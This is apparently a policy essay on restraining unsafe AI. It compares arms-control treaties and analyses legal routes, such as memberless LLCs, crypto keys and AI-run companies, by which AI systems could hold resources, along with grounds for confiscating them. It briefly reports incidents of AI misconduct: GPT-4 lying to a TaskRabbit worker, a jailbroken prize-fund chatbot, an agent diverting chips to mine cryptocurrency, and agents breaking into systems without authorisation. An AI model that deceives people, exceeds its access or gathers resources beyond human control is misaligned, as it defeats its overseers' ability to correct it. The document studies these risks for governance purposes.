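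Inspectors' tests in 1992 indicated that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Under a 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors, but the deal collapsed after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Years of UN sanctions have not made it disarm.

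### Iran since the bombing

Iran is the current test of arms control. A 2015 agreement limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, but the United States withdrew in 2018. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs.

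The IAEA formally cited Iran for an older breach. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at undeclared sites, which led to an investigation that began in 2018, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined.

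The IAEA's board was supposed to report Iran's breach to the Security Council. It repeatedly delayed doing so to give Iran more time, according to a joint statement by four Western powers (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The board voted to report the breach on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, considered new action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China have vetoes and had both voted against the referral.

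The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did contain one penalty that no veto could stop. If a participant complained of a serious breach, earlier UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, although Iran, Russia and China dispute that they were entitled to. The mechanism is a useful model for an AI treaty because an accused state's allies can't use their vetoes to protect that state, but the sanctions didn't bring the inspectors back to Iran.

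Military force has had mixed results. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, saw no sign in October 2026 that Iran was repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks. Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites ever since, and a second war began on 28 February 2026.

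The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that by mid-November the IAEA couldn't say where the 440.9 kilograms or another 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium were. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reports that Iran says it is still bound by the treaty and has not decided to leave. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that, as of 19 November, the undamaged Bushehr power plant was the only site inspectors had seen in the previous quarter.

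An attack can set a programme back but leave the attackers knowing less about what remains. This risk applies to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the idea that rivals would sabotage a dangerous AI project. Military action has twice followed IAEA findings on Iran, so the Iranian government has some reason to fear that inspections help its enemies pick targets. It has also complained that a $20 million American reward for information could turn inspectors into spies. Rewards for AI whistleblowers might raise the same concern about AI inspectors.

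### Chemical and biological weapons

States have destroyed far more weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention than under the nuclear treaty. The convention treats a toxic chemical as a banned weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds no more than that purpose requires. Chlorine is therefore legal for treating water but not for use in a bomb. A ban on unsafe AI would need a similar distinction. Inspectors can check whether a waterworks holds more chlorine than it needs, but they have no comparable way to check a model's aims.

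Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed all of it under inspection. Russia, with about 40,000 tonnes, finished in 2017, and the United States, with about 28,000, finished in 2023. Both countries missed their deadlines by years. They gave up fairly little, because gas works poorly against soldiers with masks and protective suits, and both had much better weapons. Egypt and North Korea never joined, Israel never ratified, and members may not sell certain chemicals to these three countries.

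Chemical weapons were more useful to Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, who was fighting a civil war. Syria joined the treaty banning them in September 2013 to avert American-led air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus (Hindustan Times, *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*). It declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries removed and destroyed, but the declaration was incomplete. The treaty's inspectorate later found that Assad's forces had used sarin and chlorine. In 2021 the members took away Syria's vote, a mild punishment.

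The threat of force achieved a great deal in Syria, but it did not produce an honest inventory of chemical weapons. Inspectors got proper access only after Assad fell in December 2024. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's new government, which regained its vote in July, destroyed 42 unfilled bombs in August, but 19 of the 26 questions about the original declaration are still open.

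The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and soon greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them.

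Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. This suggests that a secret AI project might not quickly produce a whistleblower. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it thought inspectors would miss violations and expose defence and trade secrets.

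### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the only one of the five agreements aimed at a commercial product. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, but scientists found that these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened this to a near-total phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Governments did not have to promise a complete ban before companies knew how well the substitutes would work.

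The Montreal Protocol required its members to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later to stop selling to them. Members also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, so a country that stayed out would lose foreign customers. A fund set up in 1990 helped poorer members pay to phase out CFCs. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Both countries joined, and every other UN member state eventually did too.

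DuPont, the largest producer, fought regulation at first but supported international limits in 1986. It could expect to sell the replacements. The main new refrigerant cost several times as much per kilogram, but a household refrigerator needs well under a kilogram, so the finished appliance cost only a little more. Christiano compares the cost of the whole job, and by that measure the efficiency gap was small. The substitutes weren't completely safe, though, because many are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

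Air samples make large-scale cheating hard to hide. In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers apparently used the chemical because it was cheaper. China cracked down, and emissions fell again.

### How far AI resembles these cases

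Nuclear power and nuclear weapons overlap, but inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that nuclear energy involves well-defined techniques and specific, unevenly distributed materials. AI chips are the nearest equivalent to those materials, but the same chip can run a safe model or an unsafe one. Baker, in a work Hatz reviews, thinks verification for AI could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early. The main reason to doubt this is that small clusters of chips could be hidden.

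The biggest difference between AI and these precedents is probably that AI can be copied. One hidden copy of a model can become thousands, whereas Iran's missing uranium does not multiply. Microbes are the closest parallel, since a laboratory can regrow a stockpile from a vial, and the biological weapons treaty had the worst breach of the five. An unsafe AI system could also pay for its own expansion, whereas the illegal CFCs in China stayed a small problem because they couldn't.

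Trade measures are more promising for AI than they were for weapons, because companies own the leading AI models, whereas governments owned most of the weapons. But CFCs brought in only a few per cent of DuPont's revenue, while AI is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. The two AI companies would have far more to lose from a ban that left them with nothing comparable to sell.

Treaties are also slow. The IAEA's board took 15 months to report its finding on Iran to the Security Council. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given AI capability, which would reduce it to about a quarter in that time. Governments might move faster after a disaster. Hatz describes how the atomic bomb led people to consider radical proposals seriously between 1944 and 1951. But the Baruch Plan failed despite the shock of Hiroshima, which Hatz contrasts with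 today's disagreement about AI's dangers.

Whether AI has a close safe substitute depends on what it is used for. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which was presumably good enough for most of them. But a slightly worse model may be no substitute for a government that wants to win an arms race. People can also think a substitute is safer than it is. The authority Baruch proposed would have leased out "denatured" nuclear material, treated to make it harder to use in bombs, and he warned that the public overestimated how much safety this gave.

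### Small advantages and large ones

Most of this history fits Christiano's view. The major powers destroyed their declared chemical weapons and stopped making CFCs, which they could easily replace, but all five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty still have their bombs. Syria also fits, since it kept and used chemical weapons, which stronger states could do without.

The Soviet biological programme fits less well. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and presumably gained little from weaponised smallpox, yet it broke the treaty on an enormous scale. Christiano's view that light regulation can cover a modest gap seems right only if cheats face some risk of exposure, and the Soviet Union faced very little for about 15 years.

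The Non-Proliferation Treaty is evidence against him in the opposite way, because more than 180 countries have promised never to build the most powerful weapon in existence. It is partly true that the bomb offered most of them little, given its cost, American protection and the risk of sanctions. But this defense makes the theory hard to test, since one can call any advantage small after a state has given it up. The five cases also provide no common scale of advantage, so they can't show whether a twofold efficiency gap would be more like CFCs or more like the bomb.

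The nuclear and ozone precedents may show that other states can change how much an advantage is worth. They used security guarantees in the nuclear case, and trade measures and funding in the ozone case. Security promises are now harder to believe. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances, which Russia broke in 2014 and again in 2022.

An AI agreement could offer safe models and cheap computing power to countries that agree not to build their own. Hatz describes one such proposal, Emery-Xu and colleagues' "NPT+", which would let only a few states have advanced AI and make them share the benefits. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked as well as it did by exempting the five states that already had the bomb. An AI treaty on that model would exempt the United States and China, the two countries it most needs to restrain if the danger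 is that developers lose control of their systems.

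## How AI systems and their supporters come to hold resources

Christiano also suggests that if states can't keep unsafe AI out of use, they could take away what it has gained. But the AI itself legally owns nothing. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, by the American law professor Shawn Bayern (2016), starts from the fact that AI systems lack legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts and appear in court in one's own name. Whatever an AI system uses normally belongs to a person, a company or a government.

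Controlling resources is different from owning them. A company treasurer can move the company's millions without owning them, and so can a program with the right passwords. Christiano's definition of safety depends on whether users keep effective control of what a system acquires, and an account can stay in a user's name long after the user has lost that control.

### Who owns what a system uses

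| Resource | Legal owner | Who can stop the system using it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or trading account in the operator's name | The operator | The operator or the bank |
| Cryptocurrency whose key the system can use | Usually the operator, or the victim if someone stole it | Anyone else who has the key; otherwise perhaps nobody until the system tries to exchange the coins |
| Assets of a company with a nominee director | The company | The director, the shareholders or a court |
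| Rented compute | The cloud company | The cloud company, or the customer who pays the bill |
| Stolen compute | The victim | The victim, after noticing |
| Work by people it pays | The workers own their wages | The workers, who can quit, and whoever controls the money |

American law generally treats a program as a tool of the person who uses it. If the program orders goods, the user has bought them, even if the user didn't expect the order. The user is therefore the obvious person for a creditor or an official to approach.

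Cryptocurrency is the hardest case. Many computers keep a shared record of who can spend which coins, and anyone who knows the right private key, a secret number, can spend them. The network doesn't check whether the spender is human. Bayern's *Of Bitcoins and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) uses this to describe "independently wealthy software", which could control money without legally owning it. If an operator deleted every copy of a key except the software's, the operator might still legally own the coins but couldn't spend them.

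A nominee is a person or company that holds property in its own name for someone else. A nominee director who signs whatever an AI proposes gives the AI a good deal of power, but only for as long as the director cooperates. The director can refuse at any moment and usually has a legal duty to use independent judgement.

In most rows of the table, too, somebody other than the AI could stop it, so an unsafe system can keep resources only if that person doesn't know what it is doing, can't act in time or doesn't want to. The developer also normally treats the system's weights as its property, so a copy running on someone else's computers without permission is, in a sense, stolen, though it may hold money of its own.

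### Companies without human members

Bayern thinks existing company law would let software get much closer to ownership. His argument uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, called members, generally don't have to pay its debts. The members write most of the company's rules in an operating agreement.

Suppose someone forms an LLC as its only member. The operating agreement commits the company to act on the decisions of a particular program, for example by paying any bill the program approves. The founder transfers money to the company and then resigns. If the company survives, it is a legal person that can own property and sign contracts. The program decides what the company does, though the program is not a legal person itself. Bayern argues that an enforceable agreement can refer to anything a court could observe, including an algorithm's output.

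Whether the company would survive is disputed. Scholars of AI and law writing for Technical.ly note that several states don't require humans to oversee an LLC, and that some allow a company to have no members, for example after they have all died. Legislators presumably had inheritance in mind. Under many statutes, a company dissolves after about 90 days without members, and lawyers disagree about how far an operating agreement can override that.

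In a post for Oxford's law faculty, Bayern (2019) doesn't think it matters much whether an LLC has no members or has members without power. An LLC could have thousands of members who are powerless because they can act only unanimously. A founder could also keep one member who has promised by contract never to change the LLC's operating agreement. There is at least a practical difference, because a court can order a powerless member to appear and answer questions, but that member may still be unable to change what the company does.

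Other critics expect judges to find a way to block the arrangement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sorts their reasons into three: that it is too far outside legal experience, that courts will fear robots taking over the world, and that law exists to promote human rights. He rejects all three as predictions of what courts would do. He may be right about a harmless company that rents out online storage. But courts can already dissolve companies that break the law, and he gives no reason to think they would lose that power over a company that was hurting people.

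A single permissive jurisdiction might be enough for such companies to spread. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the place where a company was formed to questions about its internal governance. An LLC formed in a state that tolerates memberless companies could therefore probably do business in a state that doesn't. Bayern thinks only a fundamental overhaul of business law would prevent this. The argument has had little testing in court, so it still rests mostly on a reading of statutes.

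### Delaware and Argentina

Delaware may soon offer a more open route to holding resources. In July 2026 its secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs the company Norm AI, proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Company" (AIC), which an AI agent would run day to day. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) reports that an AIC could sign contracts, own property and be sued, within a supervised trial called a regulatory sandbox. Legislators are expected to consider the draft in January 2027, and organisations would then have 30 months to apply.

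According to WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, each AI-run company would have a single member who must keep it adequately funded. The member would be liable for the company's debts only if they failed in that duty or used the company for crime or fraud. The AI agent would have to log its activities. The company could pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

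According to the headline of *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an AI business* (Cawley, 2026), the scheme needs "only a single human". But WHYY reports that the member can be a person or an entity, so an AIC could belong to another company, with the nearest human several companies away. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) also raises a big question about transparency.

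David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, worries about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is to define who is liable. For anyone who later wants to take an unsafe system's assets, the proposal has advantages over a memberless LLC because it includes a register of AI-run companies, an activity log and someone with a duty to supply capital. But a system could divert some of its earnings and build them up inside a legal person, and its owner would have little reason to look closely because the owner is not liable for the debts.

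Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a plan with fewer safeguards. Mint's *Javier Milei's proposal of an AI-run company with no humans involved* describes companies that AI would own as well as operate. They would pay low taxes, write their own governance rules and need no human shareholders. If Argentina enacted the plan as described and other countries recognised the companies, AI systems would have something very close to their own property, in a country that might not join international restrictions on AI.

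### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have instead passed laws denying AI legal personhood. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces the first such law to Idaho, where since 2022 AI, animals, the environment and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Under the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* chapter (2024), courts, legislators and rule-making agencies "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI or ten other categories, including weather and plants. Utah's definition of personhood covers the rights and duties of companies as well as individuals, so a judge there couldn't treat an AI as a limited, company-like owner either.

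The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for the legal rights of animals, challenges the Utah law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which also criticizes all of these state laws for lacking an expiry date and a procedure for reviewing the science.

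Tennessee passed a narrower law in April 2026. LegiList's *SB 837* records that the Senate cut the bill, which at first defined terms such as "life" and "natural person", to a single definition. Under it, a "person" in the state's code does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or "any type of machine". FastDemocracy's *HB 849* lists the result as Public Chapter 781, and the law firm Orrick gives 23 April as its effective date. Liebman explains that North Dakota's legislators removed the ban from their bill in 2023 and passed only a general definition of "person". Lists of such laws often include North Dakota's anyway.

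Property gets more attention in bills that haven't passed. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would stop the state from recognising AI as "capable of owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", including financial accounts and digital assets. Appointing an AI as a company's director or manager would have no legal effect. Anything an AI system generated or managed would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating that system.

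The bill's sponsor, Thad Claggett, also chairs the committee considering it. In News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, he says none of the committee's eight AI bills is ready for a vote, and legislators have until mid-December 2026 to pass them. A similar Missouri proposal, described in LegiList's *SB 1474* (2026), would also have barred AI from owning property. The legislation tracker Ungovr reports that Missouri's broader AI bills died when the session ended in May. Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood 94 to 2, but it stalled in the Senate, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* reports that a Kentucky legislator has requested a bill for 2027.

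These bans would limit AI's resources less than their wording suggests. They stop AI systems from owning property directly, which they didn't do anyway, but companies remain legal persons no matter who or what makes their decisions. A Utah court would probably accept a Delaware AIC as a company rather than as an AI. Liebman cites Linda Halsey, a scholar who sees a conflict between Idaho's ban and the legal personhood of companies that AI operates.

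Ohio's rule on who owns an AI's assets would matter more, because there would nearly always be an owner to sue. But the developer, the deployer and the operator may be different people with competing claims, and if the operator is helping the system, the rule confirms the operator's title to money that the system is using for its own ends. Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025) describes a simpler California law on responsibility, which stops developers from defending a lawsuit by claiming that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

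### The European Union and China

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, mainly so that people harmed by the robots could claim compensation. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI didn't need legal personality. The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the companies that supply and use AI. Company law remains national, and some countries' laws would block Bayern's technique. Germany, for example, requires the managing director of an ordinary limited company to be human.

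China's Civil Code recognises individuals, legal persons such as companies, and organisations without legal personality, and AI is none of these. The Hangzhou Internet Court applied this in a case where a chatbot gave a user wrong information and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that AI cannot make a binding promise of its own, and that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company that ran it. Chinese companies must also have a human legal representative, whom officials can hold to account.

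### What AI systems have controlled so far

The best-known case of an AI associated with a fortune is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a developer from New Zealand, connected to a social media account in 2024. That July the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. In October an anonymous person launched a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, the chatbot promoted it, and admirers sent coins to the chatbot's wallet. The wallet's contents were soon worth more than $1 million on paper, and the market value of all GOAT coins briefly exceeded $1 billion. But Ayrey managed the wallet and decided which posts to publish, and the coin's price depended on what traders would pay.

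In November 2024, the makers of Freysa, an online game, put a chatbot in charge of a prize fund and instructed it never to pay out. Players paid to try to persuade it otherwise, and one of them got it to release the entire fund, about $47,000. Until then, the AI had controlled the money within rules that people had written.

AI systems have directed paid work on a small scale. During a safety test in 2023, GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, after falsely claiming to have poor eyesight. Researchers had set the task and helped carry it out. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run an office shop with about $1,000. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and workers from a partner company restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. The shop's net worth fell below $800 within about a month. A website called RentAHuman, which opened in early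 2026, lets AI agents post jobs for people. The site claims tens of thousands of sign-ups, but these are people looking for work. The sign-ups don't show much about how much work agents have paid for, or how many of those agents had a person telling them what to post.

The cases involving compute are smaller financially but more worrying, because nobody asked for the behaviour. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent in training had diverted some of its assigned chips to mining cryptocurrency, but they did not publish an amount. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. In both cases, the developers could still shut the agents down.

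There seems to be no documented case of an AI system holding significant wealth that no human could take back. The sums AI systems hold are also tiny compared with those in the growth argument. Private wealth worldwide is very roughly $500 trillion, so 0.1% of it would be about $500 billion. If a system escaped human control with $10 million and nobody ever seized any of it, it would need about 16 years to reach $500 billion in the faster version of the model and 32 in the slower one, even with a tenfold productivity advantage. Reaching 0.1% of private wealth would take a few years more, because that wealth would have grown in the meantime. Unsafe AI would reach that share much sooner if rich people put their money into it.

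### People who would help

For the purposes of confiscation, a supporter is someone who knowingly helps an unsafe system keep or gain resources. Christiano's Arbital essay lists three motives: profit, shared values, and trade with someone who holds those values. These are a reasonable way to sort supporters, but they leave out people who help because an AI has deceived them or because they have become attached to it.

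**Profit** would probably attract the most people and most of the capital. Christiano compares using unsafe AI to the principal-agent problem. An employer can often get better results from an agent with different interests by giving it a larger share of the gains, and an investor might tolerate an AI diverting some resources for the same reason. There is no count of people who knowingly do this. Traders in GOAT show that people will put money behind an eccentric AI if they expect the coin's price to rise, but most would presumably have sold at the first sign of a seizure order.

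**Shared values** motivate a smaller and much less predictable group. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the learning methods behind modern AI, has argued that people should plan for AI to succeed humanity, and parts of the "effective accelerationist" movement welcome the spread of intelligence in any form. Public sympathy for AI is more widespread. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues at the Sentience Institute found that about one in five American adults thought some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. These answers don't measure willingness to help an unsafe system, since someone could support rights for a sentient AI and still want the police to stop it from stealing.

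**Trade** covers people who don't share a system's aims but take payment from a person or AI that does. Examples would be a cloud company that ignores suspicious activity because the customer pays its bills, and a nominee director who works for a fee. Workers who don't know that their client is an AI belong with the deceived. Andreessen's $50,000 shows how easily an outsider can subsidise an AI, but it isn't evidence that he shared its aims. The size of this group depends mainly on how much money is on offer.

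**Deceived people** may be numerous, but they aren't strictly supporters, because they don't know what they are helping. LEX 18 reports that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of over $893 million. Human criminals were presumably behind nearly all of these cases. But AI can apparently help to take large sums from people, and an unsafe system could use the same methods for itself.

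**Attachment** is the motive with the best evidence. In a marketing firm's survey cited by Fox News, 22% of chatbot users reported an emotional connection to a chatbot and 3% called one a romantic partner. A marketing survey is weak evidence for the exact shares, but people's reactions when companies retired models also suggest that the attachment is real. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many people had objected. When OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o again in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which could be several hundred thousand people given ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. A petition to keep the model collected around 20,000 signatures. In summer 2025, about 200 people attended a mock funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3 Sonnet, a retired Anthropic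 model.

The protesters persuaded OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available for six more months. But they were asking the company to keep selling its own model, and their subscription fees went to the company. Nobody who signed the petition gave the model money or helped it evade anyone's control.

That difference should decide who counts as a supporter. Signing a petition, suing over Utah's law or arguing that AI systems should own property is advocacy, even if an unsafe system would benefit from its success. Someone helps a system by holding its keys, letting it use their name, or running a copy after a court has ordered its removal. Some conduct is harder to classify. In a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez described users who posted texts that their chatbot persona had encouraged them to spread, some of which were meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. Most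 of this is speech, and the people doing it may need help themselves. If one of them began paying for servers to keep the persona running against its developer's wishes, officials could act on that conduct rather than on an opinion.

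## The legal grounds for taking property

A person or a company legally owns nearly everything an AI system uses, so a government that wants to take it has to justify the taking to that owner. The government can do so on five main legal grounds, which differ in what officials must prove and whether they must pay the owner.

| Ground | What officials must show | Payment to the owner |
|---|---|---|
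| Expropriation | A public purpose | Market value |
| Regulation | A danger to the public that the rule addresses | Usually none, unless the property becomes worthless |
| Confiscation | A link between the property and a crime | None |
| Emergency destruction | A danger that can't wait | Usually none |
| Sanctions freeze | That the holder meets the criteria for a sanctions list | None, but the owner keeps title |

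Legislators and judges developed these grounds for purposes such as building roads and fighting crop disease, drug trafficking and terrorism. Most of the cases here are American because most of the leading AI developers are. Many other countries' constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights also protect property.

### Buying, banning and destroying

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court* distinguishes two kinds of lawsuit. The government can go to court to buy a particular property, or an owner can sue because the government has in effect already taken it. The public use requirement rarely prevents a taking. In 2005, the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a private redevelopment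 plan.

The price of buying out a developer is a bigger problem. Anthropic was reportedly worth more than $900 billion by September 2026, roughly what the United States spends on defence in a year (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). The money would go to shareholders rather than the AI, so a buyout wouldn't leave an unsafe system as rich as before. But investors who expected to be bought out at market value would have little reason to avoid unsafe AI.

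Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a cheaper version, in which the federal government would take 50% of the stock of the major AI producers as a one-time tax. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that calling this a tax makes no difference, because the government would gain control of the companies as well as money. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court ruled that New York had taken property when it made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for a cable box. Somin dislikes state ownership in general, but he seems right about this. Sanders justifies his plan on the grounds that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so Somin's objection to it doesn't settle what a government could do about AI it had shown to be dangerous.

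The U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) is the best precedent for destroying dangerous property without paying for it. Under a Virginia law against cedar rust, a fungus that lives on red cedars but harms only apple trees, the state entomologist ordered several owners to cut down a large number of ornamental cedars near orchards. The owners could ask a court to review the order and could keep the wood, but the state paid nothing for the value of the standing trees. The Court upheld the order unanimously, although the owners had done nothing wrong. *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust* (Fischel, 2004) highlights Justice Stone's remark that the state would have been choosing between the two groups of growers even if it had done nothing. Likewise, a government that leaves unsafe AI alone is deciding who bears the losses.

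Later cases made this ground less secure. According to *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026), courts now first ask whether a rule eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property. If so, the government generally has to pay. Otherwise, courts weigh the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property for this purpose, and trade secret law is often the only legal protection for a model's weights. An order to delete the weights could therefore look like a total loss.

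The developer might still lose. Musser describes a tobacco case in which one appeal judge applied the total-loss rule to trade secrets and another thought it covered only land. In 1992 the Supreme Court wrote that owners of ordinary goods should expect that new rules may make them worthless. The government has a much weaker case if it keeps what it takes. In 2015 the Court required payment for raisins that federal officials had taken from growers to support prices, even though a limit on sales might have been lawful. A government would probably have a better case for deleting a model it considers dangerous than for taking the model and using it.

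In an emergency, officials can act first and may never have to pay. Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause* includes the 1952 opinion in *United States v. Caltex*, about oil terminals in Manila that the US Army blew up to keep Japanese forces from using them. The army paid for the fuel and vehicles it took, but the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that it owed nothing for the terminals. The ruling would be a strong precedent for wiping servers while an AI agent was spreading through them, but not for a programme of seizures that ran for years, because officials would then have time to follow an ordinary procedure.

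### Confiscation and freezes

American law can let the government confiscate property from owners who did nothing wrong. According to the Institute for Justice's *Bennis v. Michigan*, Tina and John Bennis bought a Pontiac together for $600, and he used it to meet a prostitute without her knowledge. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court let Michigan take the car without compensating her for her share.

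Congress softened the federal rule in 2000, though state laws still vary. Under the U.S. Code's *General rules for civil forfeiture proceedings*, the government must show that a crime probably produced the property or had a substantial connection to it. An owner can then keep it by proving that they didn't know about the crime, or that they did all they reasonably could to stop it once they found out. Someone who acquired the property after the crime can keep it only if they paid for it and had no good reason to suspect that it was subject to forfeiture. A nominee with no real control over the property doesn't count as an owner, which would greatly help officials seize assets that people hold for an AI.

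These grounds for taking property all require a crime. Running a model that diverts some of its output isn't in itself a crime, and in the United States a new criminal law can't punish what people did before it passed. Countries that wanted to confiscate the profits of unsafe AI would first have to make using it a crime, and a treaty could require them to do so.

A sanctions freeze doesn't require a conviction. In 2001 a United Nations committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it associated with al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his money without telling him why. The European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, finding that the EU had violated his rights to a defence, judicial protection and property (*Press Release No 60/08*, 2008). The judges accepted that officials needn't warn someone before a freeze, because the person could move the money,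 but said they must give reasons soon afterwards. The EU gave Kadi a summary of reasons and froze his money again. The European Court of Justice (2013) rejected the second freeze too, because officials had produced no evidence for their allegations.

The main American sanctions statute allows the government to freeze property only if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in it, so it may not cover the assets of an American developer or of an AI system that nobody owns.

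### Four holders

A developer whose model proves unsafe is the easiest target to stop, but its property is among the hardest to take. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the order had a plausible legal basis in export controls, although it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. An order like this immediately stops income from the models but leaves the developer with the weights and everything it has already earned. Officials could confiscate those earnings only if the developer had broken a law that was already in force.

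An investor in the developer's data centres has a stronger defence, because the same chips can do safe work. A rule against running unsafe models would leave the chips with most of their value, so the investor would have little claim to compensation. But officials would have little reason to take the chips. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would make owners move larger clusters to declared sites. The move would probably not be a taking if the owners kept the chips and could still use them. It would look much more like a taking if the government took possession of the chips or permanently switched them off.

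Confiscating a data centre as the tool of a crime would fail if the investor didn't know what its tenant was doing. Officials could address this by warning the investor, who would then find it hard to claim innocence after doing nothing. Ownership can also become harder to settle once tainted money is spent. K&L Gates' *Civil Forfeiture* describes a company that innocently accepts a tainted investment, uses it to buy land and pay bonuses, and ends up in court with its investors over who owns what.

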